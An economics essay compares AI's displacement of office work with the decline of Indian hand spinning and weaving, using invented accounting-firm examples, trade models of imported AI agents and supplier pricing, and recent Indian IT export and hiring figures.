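Bookkeeping resembles spinning because a machine can take over the whole stage of work and a correct ledger looks the same whoever prepared it. Advising clients resembles weaving because the adviser works from the ledger and has to fit the advice to the client.

In this invented example, a firm has 100 clients. Each needs 8 hours of bookkeeping a month at 10 an hour and 2 hours of advice at 30 an hour, and the fee just covers these costs. An AI agent then starts keeping the books for 10 a month per client, but an adviser has to spend half an hour checking them.

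| Stage | Monthly fee | Clients | Bookkeepers' hours | Advisers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 140 | 100 | 800 | 200 |
| Agent keeps the books | 85 | 140 | 0 | 350 |
| AI halves the time advice takes | 55 | 154 | 0 | 231 |
| Clients with routine questions leave | 55 | 64 | 0 | 96 |

In the second row, the bookkeepers are like the spinners and lose all 800 hours of work, or about five full-time jobs. The advisers are like weavers who can now buy cheap yarn. The lower fee attracts 40 more clients, and the extra advice and checking create about one full-time job.

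The third row corresponds to the flying shuttle. Each adviser can now serve more clients, but the town has a limited number of shops, so the number of clients rises by only 10%. Advisers' hours fall by a third. To keep those hours steady, the firm would have needed 233 clients.

In the last row, 90 clients with simple questions leave the firm and subscribe to an AI agent, much as buyers of plain cloth switched to power-loom cloth. The firm keeps the clients with complicated affairs and those who want to deal with a person. It may also keep some at the coarse end of the market, such as a stallholder who pays very little but needs someone to sort a shoebox of handwritten receipts.

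Halving the time advice takes would be a bigger change than researchers have usually measured. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which AI raised productivity by 20 to 60% under controlled conditions and by 15 to 30% in real workplaces. But those experiments tested older models, and more than 70% used simple tasks.

The advisers' pay depends on which tasks AI takes. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, wages can rise if AI removes the tasks that need less expertise, and fall if it allows less expert people to do a specialist's work. An accountant who used to spend most of the week on ledgers could charge more per hour once only the difficult questions were left. If AI then enabled a school-leaver to answer those questions well, many more people could compete for the work. Skill also affected weavers' pay. Nagar finds that skilled weavers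 earned well above the farm wage and kept that premium, while the least skilled earned about as much as farm labourers and moved between weaving and farming as prices changed.

The stages may also follow each other much faster than they did in cloth-making. Lancashire mechanised most of its weaving about half a century after its spinning. Calcutta's first cotton mill opened in 1832, but the city's mills did not start weaving their own yarn until after the First World War. An AI model that keeps a shop's books can often answer the shop owner's tax questions too, so tax advisers may have little time to profit from cheap bookkeeping.

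### Distance, patterns and licences

Transport costs protected Indian spinners for decades. Roy points to expensive inland transport before the railways and the long sea voyage before the Suez Canal opened in 1869. An AI supplier can serve a remote town with a decent internet connection as cheaply as a capital city. AI can therefore displace workers faster, and in all connected places at once.

Generative AI has been adopted quickly so far. Imported cloth took about forty years to win 44% of the Indian market by quantity. By 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, almost 40% of Americans were using generative AI, according to a review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. But using a tool is a much smaller step than replacing a supplier. The same review finds that traditional companies often hardly changed how they were organised, even when individual workers became more productive.

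The speed will also differ between countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scores 141 countries' exposure to AI by how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up. The scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. A country that scores 0.10 higher than another typically uses the AI model Claude about 12 times as much per working-age person. Countries with few office workers should see slower and milder displacement, at least in their home markets.

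British mills also had to find out what Indians liked to wear. In 1866 John Forbes Watson produced a guide to 18 volumes of Indian cloth samples for Britain's India Office. The guide gave each sample's size, colour and place of manufacture, and often its price. Harnetty's *‘Deindustrialization’ Revisited* describes the plan to distribute 20 sets in Britain, though officials eventually sent seven of them to India. Britain never caught up with Indian dyeing and printing in general, but it learned to make a red cloth that could compete with the famous reds of Umrer, a weaving town in central India.

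AI suppliers can adapt to local tastes much more easily than textile mills could. Changing the pattern slowed a power loom, but a language model can go from a lease in Portuguese to a letter in Tamil at almost no extra cost. The difficulty of varying what power looms made was probably the handlooms' best protection, and office workers have much less of that protection. Local professionals keep an advantage where the useful knowledge isn't written down, such as which official to ring about a delayed permit. Working in a language with little written text for a model to learn from may also protect them for longer.

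Licensing, however, gives some office workers a protection that weavers lacked. Many countries allow only a licensed auditor to sign a company's accounts and only a licensed lawyer to plead in court. These rules slow the displacement of licence holders but protect their staff much less, because a partner can legally sign accounts whether an AI agent or five bookkeepers prepared them.

Liability should slow displacement too. A customer could feel a piece of cloth before paying for it, but someone who gets bad tax advice may find out only years later, when the tax office sends a penalty. Many clients will want an adviser they can sue in a local court. But a local firm could sell that guarantee while a foreign agent did nearly all the work, and then the guarantee would protect very few jobs.

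The need for physical presence gives stronger protection. People could buy cloth without meeting the weaver, but an auditor may have to count the stock in a warehouse, and a nurse has to be at the bedside. Jobs like these will probably change rather than disappear, so the harm is milder.

Exposure scores capture little of this. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the scores measure what AI could technically do and leave out the legal, social and economic limits on its use. The scores can also mislead when a job is a chain of tasks. If AI can do nine steps of an audit but the tenth needs a person on site, the client still needs an auditor, though perhaps for only a day.

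### How fast the protected range is shrinking

The *Remote Labor Index* of Mazeika and colleagues (2025) directly measures how much work AI agents can take over entirely. Agents attempt real projects that clients have paid freelancers to do, and reviewers judge whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the American AI company Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest public model. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

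The share of projects on which even the best agent fell short of the professional therefore dropped from 97.5% to 58.7% in thirteen months. By coincidence, handlooms' share of the Indian cloth market, measured by area, fell by a similar amount between 1820 and 1860, from nearly all of it to about 56%. The market share measures what people bought, but the index measures only what agents can do, and professionals will probably lose business some time after agents match their work. The handlooms' share stopped falling around 1880, at about 32%, and hardly changed over the next sixty years, because most of the cloth they still made did not suit power looms. There is no sign yet of where AI agents will reach a similar limit.

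Even an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can take work from people. Suppose a freelancer charges 200 for a project, and a client can have an agent try it for 10 and spend 30 on checking the result. If the agent fails, the client hires the freelancer. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first raises the average cost to 235, so the client would do better to hire the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it lowers the average cost to about 157. The break-even success rate is 20%. If these invented prices are realistic, the best agents passed that rate at some point during those thirteen months.

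The cost of checking matters a great deal. If checking cost 100 instead of 30, the agent would have to succeed 55% of the time before it was worth trying. Clients can judge a logo fairly quickly, but they may need another accountant to check a tax return.

Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most office work, because the client has already described the job to a stranger who can deliver it online. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues class a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four counts: the knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how closely it is tied to other tasks, and how much it depends on context. By that standard, keeping a shop's books is simple, while advising the owner's children on whether to sell the shop is complex. An agent's high score on the index is little evidence that it could give such advice well.

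### Where displaced people go

In the classic account of Indian deindustrialisation, weavers who could not undersell the mills became farm labourers. Haynes, in *Small Town Capitalism in Western India*, thinks this leaves out a great deal. Many weavers in western India migrated long distances to small weaving towns, where some opened workshops and hired others. The old handloom towns later switched to electric looms. By the 1990s Surat and Bhiwandi each had about 250,000 looms, according to official figures, mostly in workshops with fewer than thirty workers. Descendants of the original artisans often ran the firms.

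Former office workers might do something similar, for example by starting small accounting firms that rely on AI agents. That would make displacement milder, but there would be enough clients for only a few such accounting firms. The other workers would mostly have to look for informal work, such as driving or street trading, or for jobs in care. AI does not threaten care work in the same way, because care needs someone in the room. But the number of paid carers depends on what families and governments can afford, and a country whose professionals have just lost their incomes will be able to afford fewer.

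Workers who lose their jobs in rich countries can no longer fall back on farming. It provides only 0.4% of jobs in the United States, compared with 35% in India and 73% in Mozambique, according to Murugan and colleagues. They put office and professional work, a category that includes teachers and doctors, at 61% of jobs in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

India therefore has a smaller share of its workers at risk, but they could face a proportionally larger pay cut if they had to move to other work. That 14% of jobs accounts for 30.4% of Indian wages, which implies that office and professional jobs pay on average about 2.7 times as much as other jobs, compared with about 1.8 times in the United States. A hand spinner in Bihar around 1810, by contrast, lost a part-time income that had always been much lower than a labourer's, although she often had no other way to earn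 money.

Women may again bear more of the loss. Murugan and colleagues find that women are more exposed to AI than men in 126 of the 138 countries compared, mainly because more of them do office and sales work. India and Pakistan are exceptions, because many women there work on farms or in household businesses. In the Philippines, which does a lot of office work for foreign companies, women's exposure score is about a third higher than men's.

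Some displaced weavers could go back to their looms. India had more of them in 1900 than before the losses of the 1860s and 1870s, because demand for handloom cloth recovered. Accountants could return to their work only if demand for human advice also recovered, which seems less likely if agents keep improving.

### Fees and earnings as a test

Pay is a better guide than job numbers to whether accountants are in the position of spinners or of weavers, because both trades lost jobs. Nagar finds that spinners' earnings fell along with the price of machine-made yarn until most of them gave up, whereas the average earnings of those who kept weaving held up.

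Some freelancers already seem to be losing work to AI, as hand spinners lost work to machines. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that demand on online platforms for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, has fallen by 20 to 50%. Translators' posted rates have fallen too. Lower rates alone would be weaker evidence of lost work, because handloom cloth also became cheaper after 1900 while weavers were selling more of it.

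For accountants, an economist could track the fee for one difficult job, such as settling the tax on the sale of a family business, in a country where AI advice keeps getting cheaper. This fee is a better measure than average pay, which can rise just because the worst-paid accountants have left. If clients still pay people roughly the old fee, accountants are in the weavers' position, even if there are fewer accountants. If the fee falls with the price of AI advice, and accountants also get fewer of these jobs and earn less per hour on them, they are in the spinners' position.

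## Who keeps the savings when a country buys AI agents abroad?

The São Paulo accounting firm, whose bookkeepers cost 60 a month, would replace them with an AI agent whether it cost 30 or 55, but at 55 most of the benefit goes to the supplier in California. Levy Yeyati extends this problem to a whole economy and works out when buying agents abroad makes a country poorer. The answer depends mainly on the agent's price, whether the firms that use it export, and whether wages can still fall.

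### How the price splits the saving

The economy in Levy Yeyati's model has three parts. The first sells tradable goods and services at a fixed world price. The second, local services such as bookkeeping for shops, has only local customers. AI agents can do some of the tasks in both. The third, which includes care and other personal services, needs people for every task, so displaced workers may look for jobs there.

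Wages fall when workers compete for fewer jobs, but only until they reach the reservation wage, the lowest at which people will take paid work. While wages are above it, everyone who wants work finds it. Once wages reach it, any further drop in demand for labour leaves people without paid hours.

The price of an agent lies somewhere between what the supplier spends to run it and what the buyer would spend on people to do the same work:

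price = s × cost of human work + (1 − s) × supplier's cost

Here s is the supplier's bargaining share, the fraction of the saving that the supplier keeps. If bookkeepers cost 60 and the agent costs its supplier 10 to run, the saving is 50. The supplier keeps 20 of it at a price of 30, so s is 0.4, and 45 at a price of 55, so s is 0.9.

If the supplier has a large bargaining share, the price stays high even if its costs collapse. With a share of 0.4, the firm would still pay 24 for the agent if it cost the supplier nothing to run.

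### Why a small import bill can cause a large loss

Brazil has to pay a foreign supplier with something foreigners want, which means tradables. Unless it borrows, it must either produce more of them or consume fewer.

Levy Yeyati models the structure of Brazil's economy on its 2014 accounts, which predate generative AI. Tradables made up 36.4% of household spending, local services that agents might partly take over made up 35.4%, and services that need people made up 28.3%. If national income is 100 and nobody uses agents yet, Brazil produces and consumes tradables worth 36.4.

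In the model, agents bought from abroad now do half of the tasks in local services. Paying for all the tasks takes 49.4% of the sector's revenue, and the rest goes to the owners of offices, equipment and other capital. The agents' half of the tasks therefore sends 24.7% of the revenue abroad. This percentage stays the same whatever the agents cost, because firms respond to lower prices by buying more of the agents' work.

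If Brazil's output of tradables stays at 36.4, national income has to fall to about 81 for the accounts to balance. Brazilians then consume 29 of the tradables and export the remaining 7 to pay for agents.

Income has fallen by 19, although the bill for agents is only 7. Brazilians spend just over a third of their money on tradables, so to free 1 unit of tradables for the supplier they must cut their total spending by about 2.75. Most of the money they stop spending would have gone to other Brazilians. Carers and hairdressers lose 19% of their paid hours too, although no agent can do their jobs.

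Brazil could borrow to avoid the fall. It would need 8.7 a year, more than the bill of 7, because people who kept spending as before would also buy more services produced with agents.

Productivity figures would not show any of this. If agents cost half as much as the people they replace, local services produce 7% more than before with 60% fewer paid hours, so output per paid hour is about 2.6 times as high. This figure includes what the agents produce but leaves out the time they spend on it and the payments to their supplier.

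### Why exporters have an offset

A software exporter can use an agent to win foreign orders that help pay for it, but a firm that does bookkeeping for local shops cannot. Levy Yeyati expresses this difference as two thresholds for the supplier's bargaining share, one for tradables and one for local services. If the supplier's share is above a sector's threshold, giving agents a few more tasks in that sector lowers the country's value added at constant prices, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run. Value added here is what the country produces minus the agents it imports, both valued at the starting prices. For Brazil, the thresholds are about 0.66 in tradables and 0.15 in local services.

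The thresholds are easier to interpret as prices. A supplier with a bargaining share of 0.15 never charges less than 15% of the cost of human work. So in local services, giving agents more tasks raises Brazil's value added only if their price is below about a seventh of the cost of human work. In tradables, the limit is about two-thirds. A bargaining share below the threshold does not guarantee a gain, because the price may still be too high if the agent is expensive to run.

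The São Paulo firm pays half as much for the agent as its bookkeepers cost, so the price falls between the two thresholds. If wages cannot fall, the firm's switch to the agent lowers Brazil's value added because its clients are local. A software exporter that got the same deal would raise Brazil's value added.

### How much exports must grow

Suppose agents do half the tasks in local services and a quarter of the tasks in tradables. Starting from no agents at all, tradable output has to grow by this factor to keep national income level:

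(1 + (γN/γT) × βN × mN) ÷ (1 − βT × mT)

The γ terms are the shares of household spending that go to local services (N) and tradables (T). The β terms are the shares of each sector's revenue that pay for tasks, and the m terms are the shares of tasks that agents do. With Brazil's values:

(1 + (0.354/0.364) × 0.494 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.583 × 0.25) = 1.240 ÷ 0.854 = 1.45

Tradable output must therefore grow by about 45%. The numerator covers the agents used in local services, which alone would require growth of 24%. The denominator accounts for the exporters' own agents, since exporters keep only about 85% of their revenue in Brazil after paying for them.

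Whether output grows that much depends on how far agents reduce exporters' costs. The table shows the model's results for Brazil at four prices, assuming wages start at the reservation wage and everybody has work. Prices are percentages of the cost of human work, and the other columns show changes from the starting point.

| Agent's price | Tradable output | National income | Consumption | Paid hours |
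|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | +11% | −24% | −15% | −33% |
| 50% | +27% | −12% | −3% | −23% |
| 40% | +38% | −5% | +4% | −17% |
| 25% | +62% | +12% | +22% | −2% |

When agents cost half as much as human work, they raise tradable output by 27%, well short of the 45% needed for income to break even. To reach that point, the price of agents has to fall to about 34% of the cost of human work.

Consumption breaks even sooner, at a price of about 46%, because agents make local services cheaper. At a price of 40%, Brazilians earn 5% less in total but can buy 4% more with what they earn. Paid hours have fallen by 17%, and a family whose members have all kept their jobs would gain more than 4%, because the average includes people who have lost their work.

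Paid hours fall even in the last row, where income rises by 12%, so a country can gain overall from cheap agents and still have fewer hours of paid work.

### What if wages can fall?

The losses in production depend on the reservation wage. If wages can fall until everybody has work, those losses disappear. Displaced bookkeepers then produce something else, and each task that goes to a cheaper agent adds to the country's production, even after the country pays the supplier. The bookkeepers may earn much less, but that is a problem of distribution, as in the standard case for gains from trade.

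Levy Yeyati also considers economies where the reservation wage is a quarter or a half below the starting wage. Losses are smaller in these economies, and in some of them consumption never falls. A country's unemployment rate doesn't indicate how close its wages are to the reservation wage, because people are out of work for many other reasons.

In Latin America, many people can't afford to turn down badly paid work. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) point out in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* that more than two-thirds of workers in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras have informal jobs, without legal protection or social insurance. In their model of a typical Latin American economy, people who lose formal jobs to imported AI can move into informal work. If Brazil adjusted this way, total production would be higher than in the table, and more of the harm would come from low pay.

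Montes-Rojas and colleagues also question whether AI must replace workers. In their model, cheaper imported AI reduces demand for formal workers if it replaces them, but creates formal jobs and raises wages if it complements them. Levy Yeyati assumes that AI agents are perfect substitutes for people on every task they can do, which fits an agent that produces a finished set of accounts better than a tool that helps an accountant.

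A weaker currency could also soften the losses. Levy Yeyati fixes the reservation wage in terms of tradables, roughly like fixing it in dollars. If Brazil's currency lost value and workers accepted the same pay in reais, their labour would become cheaper to foreign customers and exporters could expand. This benefit would shrink if workers then demanded higher pay to cover more expensive imports.

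Other assumptions probably make the results too optimistic. The model lets Brazil sell any amount of tradables at the same world price, but that price may drop if exporters in many countries adopt agents at once. At the reservation wage, a 10% drop would lower Brazil's income by about 22% in the model. An effect that large is a reason to doubt the exact numbers, but it shows how much the exporters' offset depends on steady prices.

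Exporters also need to be able to expand. Mexico would have to increase its tradable output by only 27% in the same scenario, because its firms spend a smaller share of their revenue on tasks. But when agents cost half as much as human work, Mexico's tradable output rises by just 5% in the model. That figure comes from treating all non-labour income as a return on capital that cannot grow. Levy Yeyati therefore also tries much stronger output responses, based on American factories, which make consumption gains more likely, especially for Mexico.

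### When the contract comes up for renewal

The supplier's price depends on what it would cost the buyer to go back to human workers, and that cost rises if the country loses skilled bookkeepers.

Suppose that after five years the São Paulo firm would have to pay 80 for people to do its accounts, up from 60. The agent still costs the supplier 10 to run, and the supplier's bargaining share is still 0.4. The renewal price is then 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 38, up from 30. The supplier can charge more for the same agent because the firm's alternative has become more expensive.

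The firm may expect this and still switch, because if it alone kept its bookkeepers, it would pay more now and face the same renewal price later.

Import statistics might not show the damage. If the price of agents rises from 30 to 38 and Brazilian firms keep spending the same total, the import bill stays the same, but the firms get about a fifth less work done and the supplier makes more profit.

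A rival supplier can prevent this. If the firm could move to another agent for 28, including the cost of transferring its records, the first supplier could not charge 38. Further loss of local skill would then not affect the price. Suppliers may also offer early discounts to win customers, which would give back some of the later profit in advance. Exporters might preserve skills if cheap agents helped them grow enough to employ as many people as before.

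### Two fees and the double harm

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, look more closely at how a powerful supplier sets its prices. Their main model has two sectors that serve only local customers, so a country gets no help from selling more abroad. One sector can adopt imported AI, and the other has to absorb the workers whom the AI displaces.

The supplier can charge an access fee, which a firm pays to use the AI at all, and a usage fee, which rises with the amount of work the AI does. The usage fee raises the cost of each unit firms produce, so customers pay more. The access fee is a fixed cost, so the market can support fewer firms and customers have less choice. If the access fee is as large as a firm's other fixed costs, the number of firms halves for a given national income.

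An access fee can turn a country's average gain from AI into a loss. In an invented example, half of all spending goes to the sector that adopts AI, and customers switch fairly readily between its firms (an elasticity of 5). AI cuts the cost of each unit by 20%, while lower wages and payments abroad reduce national income by 5%. Without an access fee, people are 5.5% better off on average. If the fee is as large as firms' other fixed costs and income still falls by 5%, they are 3% worse off.

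In Athey and Scott Morton's "double harm", workers lose their jobs to AI and then, when the AI's price rises, pay more for the products of the firms that use it. Firms in the model either adopt the AI or do without it, so once they have adopted it, a moderate price increase doesn't lead them to rehire anyone. Economists would normally expect displaced workers to gain when the machine that replaced them becomes more expensive, because firms would then hire some of them back.

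A hypothetical clerk earns 100 when the general price level is 100. When AI arrives, her wage falls to 80 in her new job and prices fall to 90, so her pay buys 11% less than before. Then the supplier raises its fees. Her wage recovers to 82, but prices climb back to 98, so her pay now buys 16% less than before AI.

The second harm does not always follow. If households spend little on the sector that uses AI, more expensive AI hardly affects their cost of living. Displaced workers may also gain from higher fees if the other sector needs them and cannot easily replace them with more skilled workers.

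Displaced workers limit the supplier's power. When most firms have laid off their clerks, clerks' wages fall, so a firm can go back to employing people cheaply. This counteracts the rise in renewal prices, but the cost of human work depends on skill as well as wages. If wages fall by 20% but clerks also get 25% less done per hour, the same work costs about 7% more. Once wages fall to the reservation wage, only the loss of skill affects the cost.

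Firms adopt the AI only if it is still worthwhile after they pay both the access fee and the per-unit fee. Suppose human-only production costs 100 per unit, and production with AI still requires skilled labour costing 20 per unit. With no access fee, the supplier can charge up to 80 per unit. If it also charges an access fee as large as firms' other fixed costs, it can charge at most about 64 per unit, assuming the same elasticity of 5 and unchanged wages.

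Capping one fee therefore shifts profit to the other. If a regulator limits the usage fee to 64, the supplier can add an access fee. If the regulator bans access fees instead, the supplier can raise its usage fee to 80. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that effective regulation has to cover both fees.

### Who will pay for AI, and how?

People worry about a "double whammy", in which workers lose their jobs and a monopolist then takes the gains by charging a lot for AI. The economist Catherine Tucker thinks this worry assumes that everyone will pay a monthly subscription whose price can rise without limit. She published a reply to Athey and Scott Morton, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025), and described her argument on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025).

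Tucker's main example is the early internet. Around 1997, browsers had a menu of "channels", and people feared that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a good place on it. The menus soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the internet instead. If advertisers pay for AI, Tucker expects the costs to consumers to be more uneven and probably smaller. She also notes that new companies have entered the AI market far more easily than people predicted two years earlier.

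Tucker's point about entry is a serious objection to any model with a single supplier, but her point about advertising has less force for agents that do office work. An accounting firm is unlikely to want an agent funded by showing advertisements to the firm's clients. Tucker allows that businesses may be the main buyers, in which case the outcome depends on the level of competition among the suppliers and among the firms that buy from them.

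### What falling prices reveal

Competition among AI model developers has been strong so far. They usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Du also calculates a standard index of market concentration, which is 10,000 for a monopoly and lower when more firms share the market. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized competitors to five.

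The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports a similar trend. After adjusting for improvements in quality, the price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers whose models offer the best performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and a model usually keeps that position for only a few months.

If token prices were the price of finished work, these figures would make a large bargaining share unlikely. In Levy Yeyati's model, a supplier with a share of 0.4 never charges less than 40% of the cost of human work. An agent that initially cost no more than human work could therefore get at most 60% cheaper while human costs stayed the same. If its price fell by 80%, the supplier's share could be at most 0.2.

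A firm that buys an agent pays for completed accounts, and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. The OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI could rise even as tokens get cheaper. The company that sells the agent may also differ from the one that developed the model, and the seller can keep some of the saving.

Not all customers choose the cheapest model, either. *State of AI* (2026) examines 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and finds that total demand responds little to price. Companies pay high prices for models they trust with critical work, while many nearly free models attract few users. Suppliers of the best models therefore have some power over prices, even in a crowded market.

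Other parts of the industry have much less competition. The OECD reports that three companies had 74% of the world market for cloud computing in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90% of the market for the chips most used in AI. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that economies of scale might later concentrate the model business in a few firms too, and that companies which own several stages of production might use one to gain an advantage in another.

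Nobody has yet measured the supplier's bargaining share, and an invoice doesn't show enough to calculate it. The São Paulo firm pays 30 for its agent and would pay 60 for bookkeepers. If the supplier spends 10 to run the agent, its share is 0.4. If it spends 25, its share is only 0.14. The price and the immediate effect on Brazil are the same in both cases. But if running costs fall to 1, the supplier with the larger share charges about 25, while the other charges about 9.

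A researcher could therefore learn a lot by tracking what firms pay for the same finished job, including the cost of checking it, as AI becomes cheaper to run. Prices in small countries would be especially useful. Athey and Scott Morton point out that even if several AI companies compete worldwide, some may not adapt their products for a small country. Model developers could then cut their prices every few months while the only agent that can handle that country's tax forms stays expensive.

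## What has happened to office workers in trading partners so far

India sells more outsourced office work than any other country, and its central bank surveys the exporters every year, so it is the best place to look for export-market loss. Its exports of software services, which include programming, call centres and bookkeeping, rose 8.2% to $221.4 billion in the year to March 2026. According to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026), the 2,363 companies that replied to the survey, out of 7,569 contacted, account for about 89% of estimated exports.

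The table adds figures from the Reserve Bank of India's release for the previous year. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and years end in March.

| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 125.5 | 131.3 | 147.0 | +12% |
| Outsourced business processes | 50.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 | +0.4% |
| Engineering services | 9.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | +11% |
| Software products | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | −6% |
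| Total | 190.7 | 204.7 | 221.4 | +8.2% |

Growth was faster by other measures. India's software exports rose 12.8% in its balance-of-payments accounts, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). Technology exports as a whole grew by about 13%, judging by figures from Nasscom, the industry's trade body.

Sales to the United States grew by 10.5%, which accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase. If many American companies were using AI to bring work back to the United States, as Opendoor did, these sales should have weakened first.

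The weakness is in outsourced business processes, which include payroll, bookkeeping and customer support. Their exports stalled in dollar terms after growing by 11% the year before. The exchange rate explains part of this. The rupee lost about 4% of its value against the dollar between the two years, so sales grew by nearly 5% in rupees, the currency in which exporters pay their Indian staff.

AI may already have taken work in some categories of business-process exports. In the year to March 2025, exports of medical transcription and document management fell by 83% in rupees, from about $0.8 billion to $0.1 billion. Personnel administration fell by 25%, and content and publishing by 12%. The steep fall in transcription could also mean that a large exporter changed how it described its business. Before these falls, the three categories together made up only about 3% of business-process exports.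 Accounting, bookkeeping and tax work, which many people expect AI to take over early, grew by 15%.

### The multinationals' own offices

India's best-known IT companies have captured little of the recent growth. The combined revenue of the ten largest listed firms rose 3.6% to $93.3 billion in the year to March 2026. Business Standard calculates that that revenue equals 45.8% of India's software exports, down from 71.9% in 2017–18. Because the revenue includes sales by subsidiaries abroad, the firms' foreign-currency earnings in India are a better measure. These were $67.3 billion, or 33% of exports, the lowest share in at least 21 years.

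The most likely explanation is that multinationals now do more of the work in their own Indian offices, called global capability centres. IANS's *India's GCC industry records revenue of $98.4 billion in FY26* (2026) reports estimates that India had 2,117 of these centres in the year to March 2026, with more than 2.36 million staff and revenue of $98.4 billion. The estimates come from an office-space company and a consultancy, which both benefit from interest in these centres. In IANS's *India hosts half of the world's GCCs* (2026), the government's chief economic adviser gives similar staff numbers but says only that revenue has passed $60 billion and is approaching $100 billion.

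Much of the work has moved from the big firms to other employers in the same cities. This shift began in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have started it. The big firms' slow growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is taking India's work.

The change of employer affects who gains from automating work with AI. An Indian IT company that automates a task keeps part of the saving until its client negotiates a lower price, whereas a bank whose own Bangalore office automates the same task gets the whole saving at once. The office's revenue is also a weaker sign of demand than an IT company's, because the office usually bills its parent company based on its own costs. Higher salaries in Bangalore can therefore raise India's recorded exports even if the office does no more work.

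### Lower prices for the same work

Clients are using AI to argue for lower prices. The head of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian firm, said its clients wanted the same work for 25% to 30% less, according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026). A firm that accepts a 25% cut needs a third more work to earn the same revenue. Industry executives also said they were losing some work because customers used AI to do it in-house.

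The Japanese bank Nomura estimates that AI-related price cuts will take 3% to 4% off Indian IT companies' revenue in the year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). The article also reports that AI now saves clients 25% to 40%, compared with the usual renewal discount of 15% to 25% before AI.

The timing of contract renewals can explain most of the difference. Suppose contracts last four years, so a quarter come up for renewal each year, and AI raises the renewal discount from 20% to 32%. The extra 12 percentage points apply to a quarter of the firm's revenue, which reduces its total revenue by 3% that year. Revenue falls by about as much in each of the next three years, until every contract has been renewed at the larger discount.

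Nomura thinks the drag could start to ease within two or three quarters, because much of the business has already had its first round. But the brokerage Systematix says in webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026) that rapid advances in AI could put more pressure on prices in the near to medium term, even as demand for new AI projects grows. Nomura's forecast holds only if clients don't soon demand a second round, which looks optimistic while AI is improving this quickly. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that contracts are getting shorter and clients increasingly reopen them before they expire.

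Some firms have changed how they charge. At Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT company, about 80% of contracts for finance, personnel and similar business services now tie payment to results. A person familiar with the figures told Reuters that the proportion had doubled since late 2023. If the fee is fixed, TCS keeps the saving when it needs fewer people, at least until renewal. Other deals give more to the client. Cognizant agreed to split AI savings with the German lorry-maker Daimler Truck. HCLTech accepted no payment for the first year of a contract with the energy company E.ON.

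Lower export prices worsen India's terms of trade even if nobody is dismissed. This can go unnoticed for years if a growing volume of work keeps export revenue up.

### Who is losing work in India?

TCS cut nearly 20,000 jobs in 2025. Its workforce has since grown for three quarters in a row and reached 598,056 in September 2026, according to *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). The five largest Indian IT firms together added 16,055 people between April and September, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025.

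Hiring is still slow by past standards. In Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026), Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight expects the five to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people over the full year, the fewest in a decade. Since they employ more than a million, their workforce would grow by 3% to 4%, about the same as his figure for the industry's revenue growth. If AI already allowed these firms to expand without hiring, their revenue would be growing clearly faster than their staff, which is not the case on Vasu's figures.

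Layoffs are now concentrated among workers with five to twelve years' experience who maintain software, test it by hand or provide routine technical support. Neeti Sharma of the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital says companies are laying off more of these workers than they are replacing. Hiring for AI, cloud, security and specialised engineering jobs is growing by about 16% a year, while IT hiring overall has fallen by 3%. Sharma doubts that many of those who lose routine jobs have the skills for the new ones.

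Graduates have done better than expected at the largest firms. UnearthInsight estimates that they made up 60% to 65% of the net increase in staff. TCS expects to hire 25,000 graduates this year and Infosys 20,000. One possible reason is that AI assistance helps beginners most, so a firm can give a lower-paid graduate work that used to need someone with several years' experience. But The Economist reports that AI is making life harder for many graduates, and the hiring plans of a few large employers don't show how graduates are doing across the country.

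### How exports can grow while junior jobs shrink

Export revenue depends on the price and volume of the work, and the number of junior jobs depends on how much of that work juniors do. For example, an Indian firm might charge 100 for a project that takes 8 months of junior work and 2 months of senior work. If AI halves the junior work, and the firm cuts its price by 25% and wins 44% more projects, its revenue rises by 8% while the total junior work falls by 28%.

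| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 100 | 144 |
| Price of each | 100 | 75 |
| Export revenue | 10,000 | 10,800 |
| Months of junior work | 800 | 576 |
| Months of senior work | 200 | 288 |

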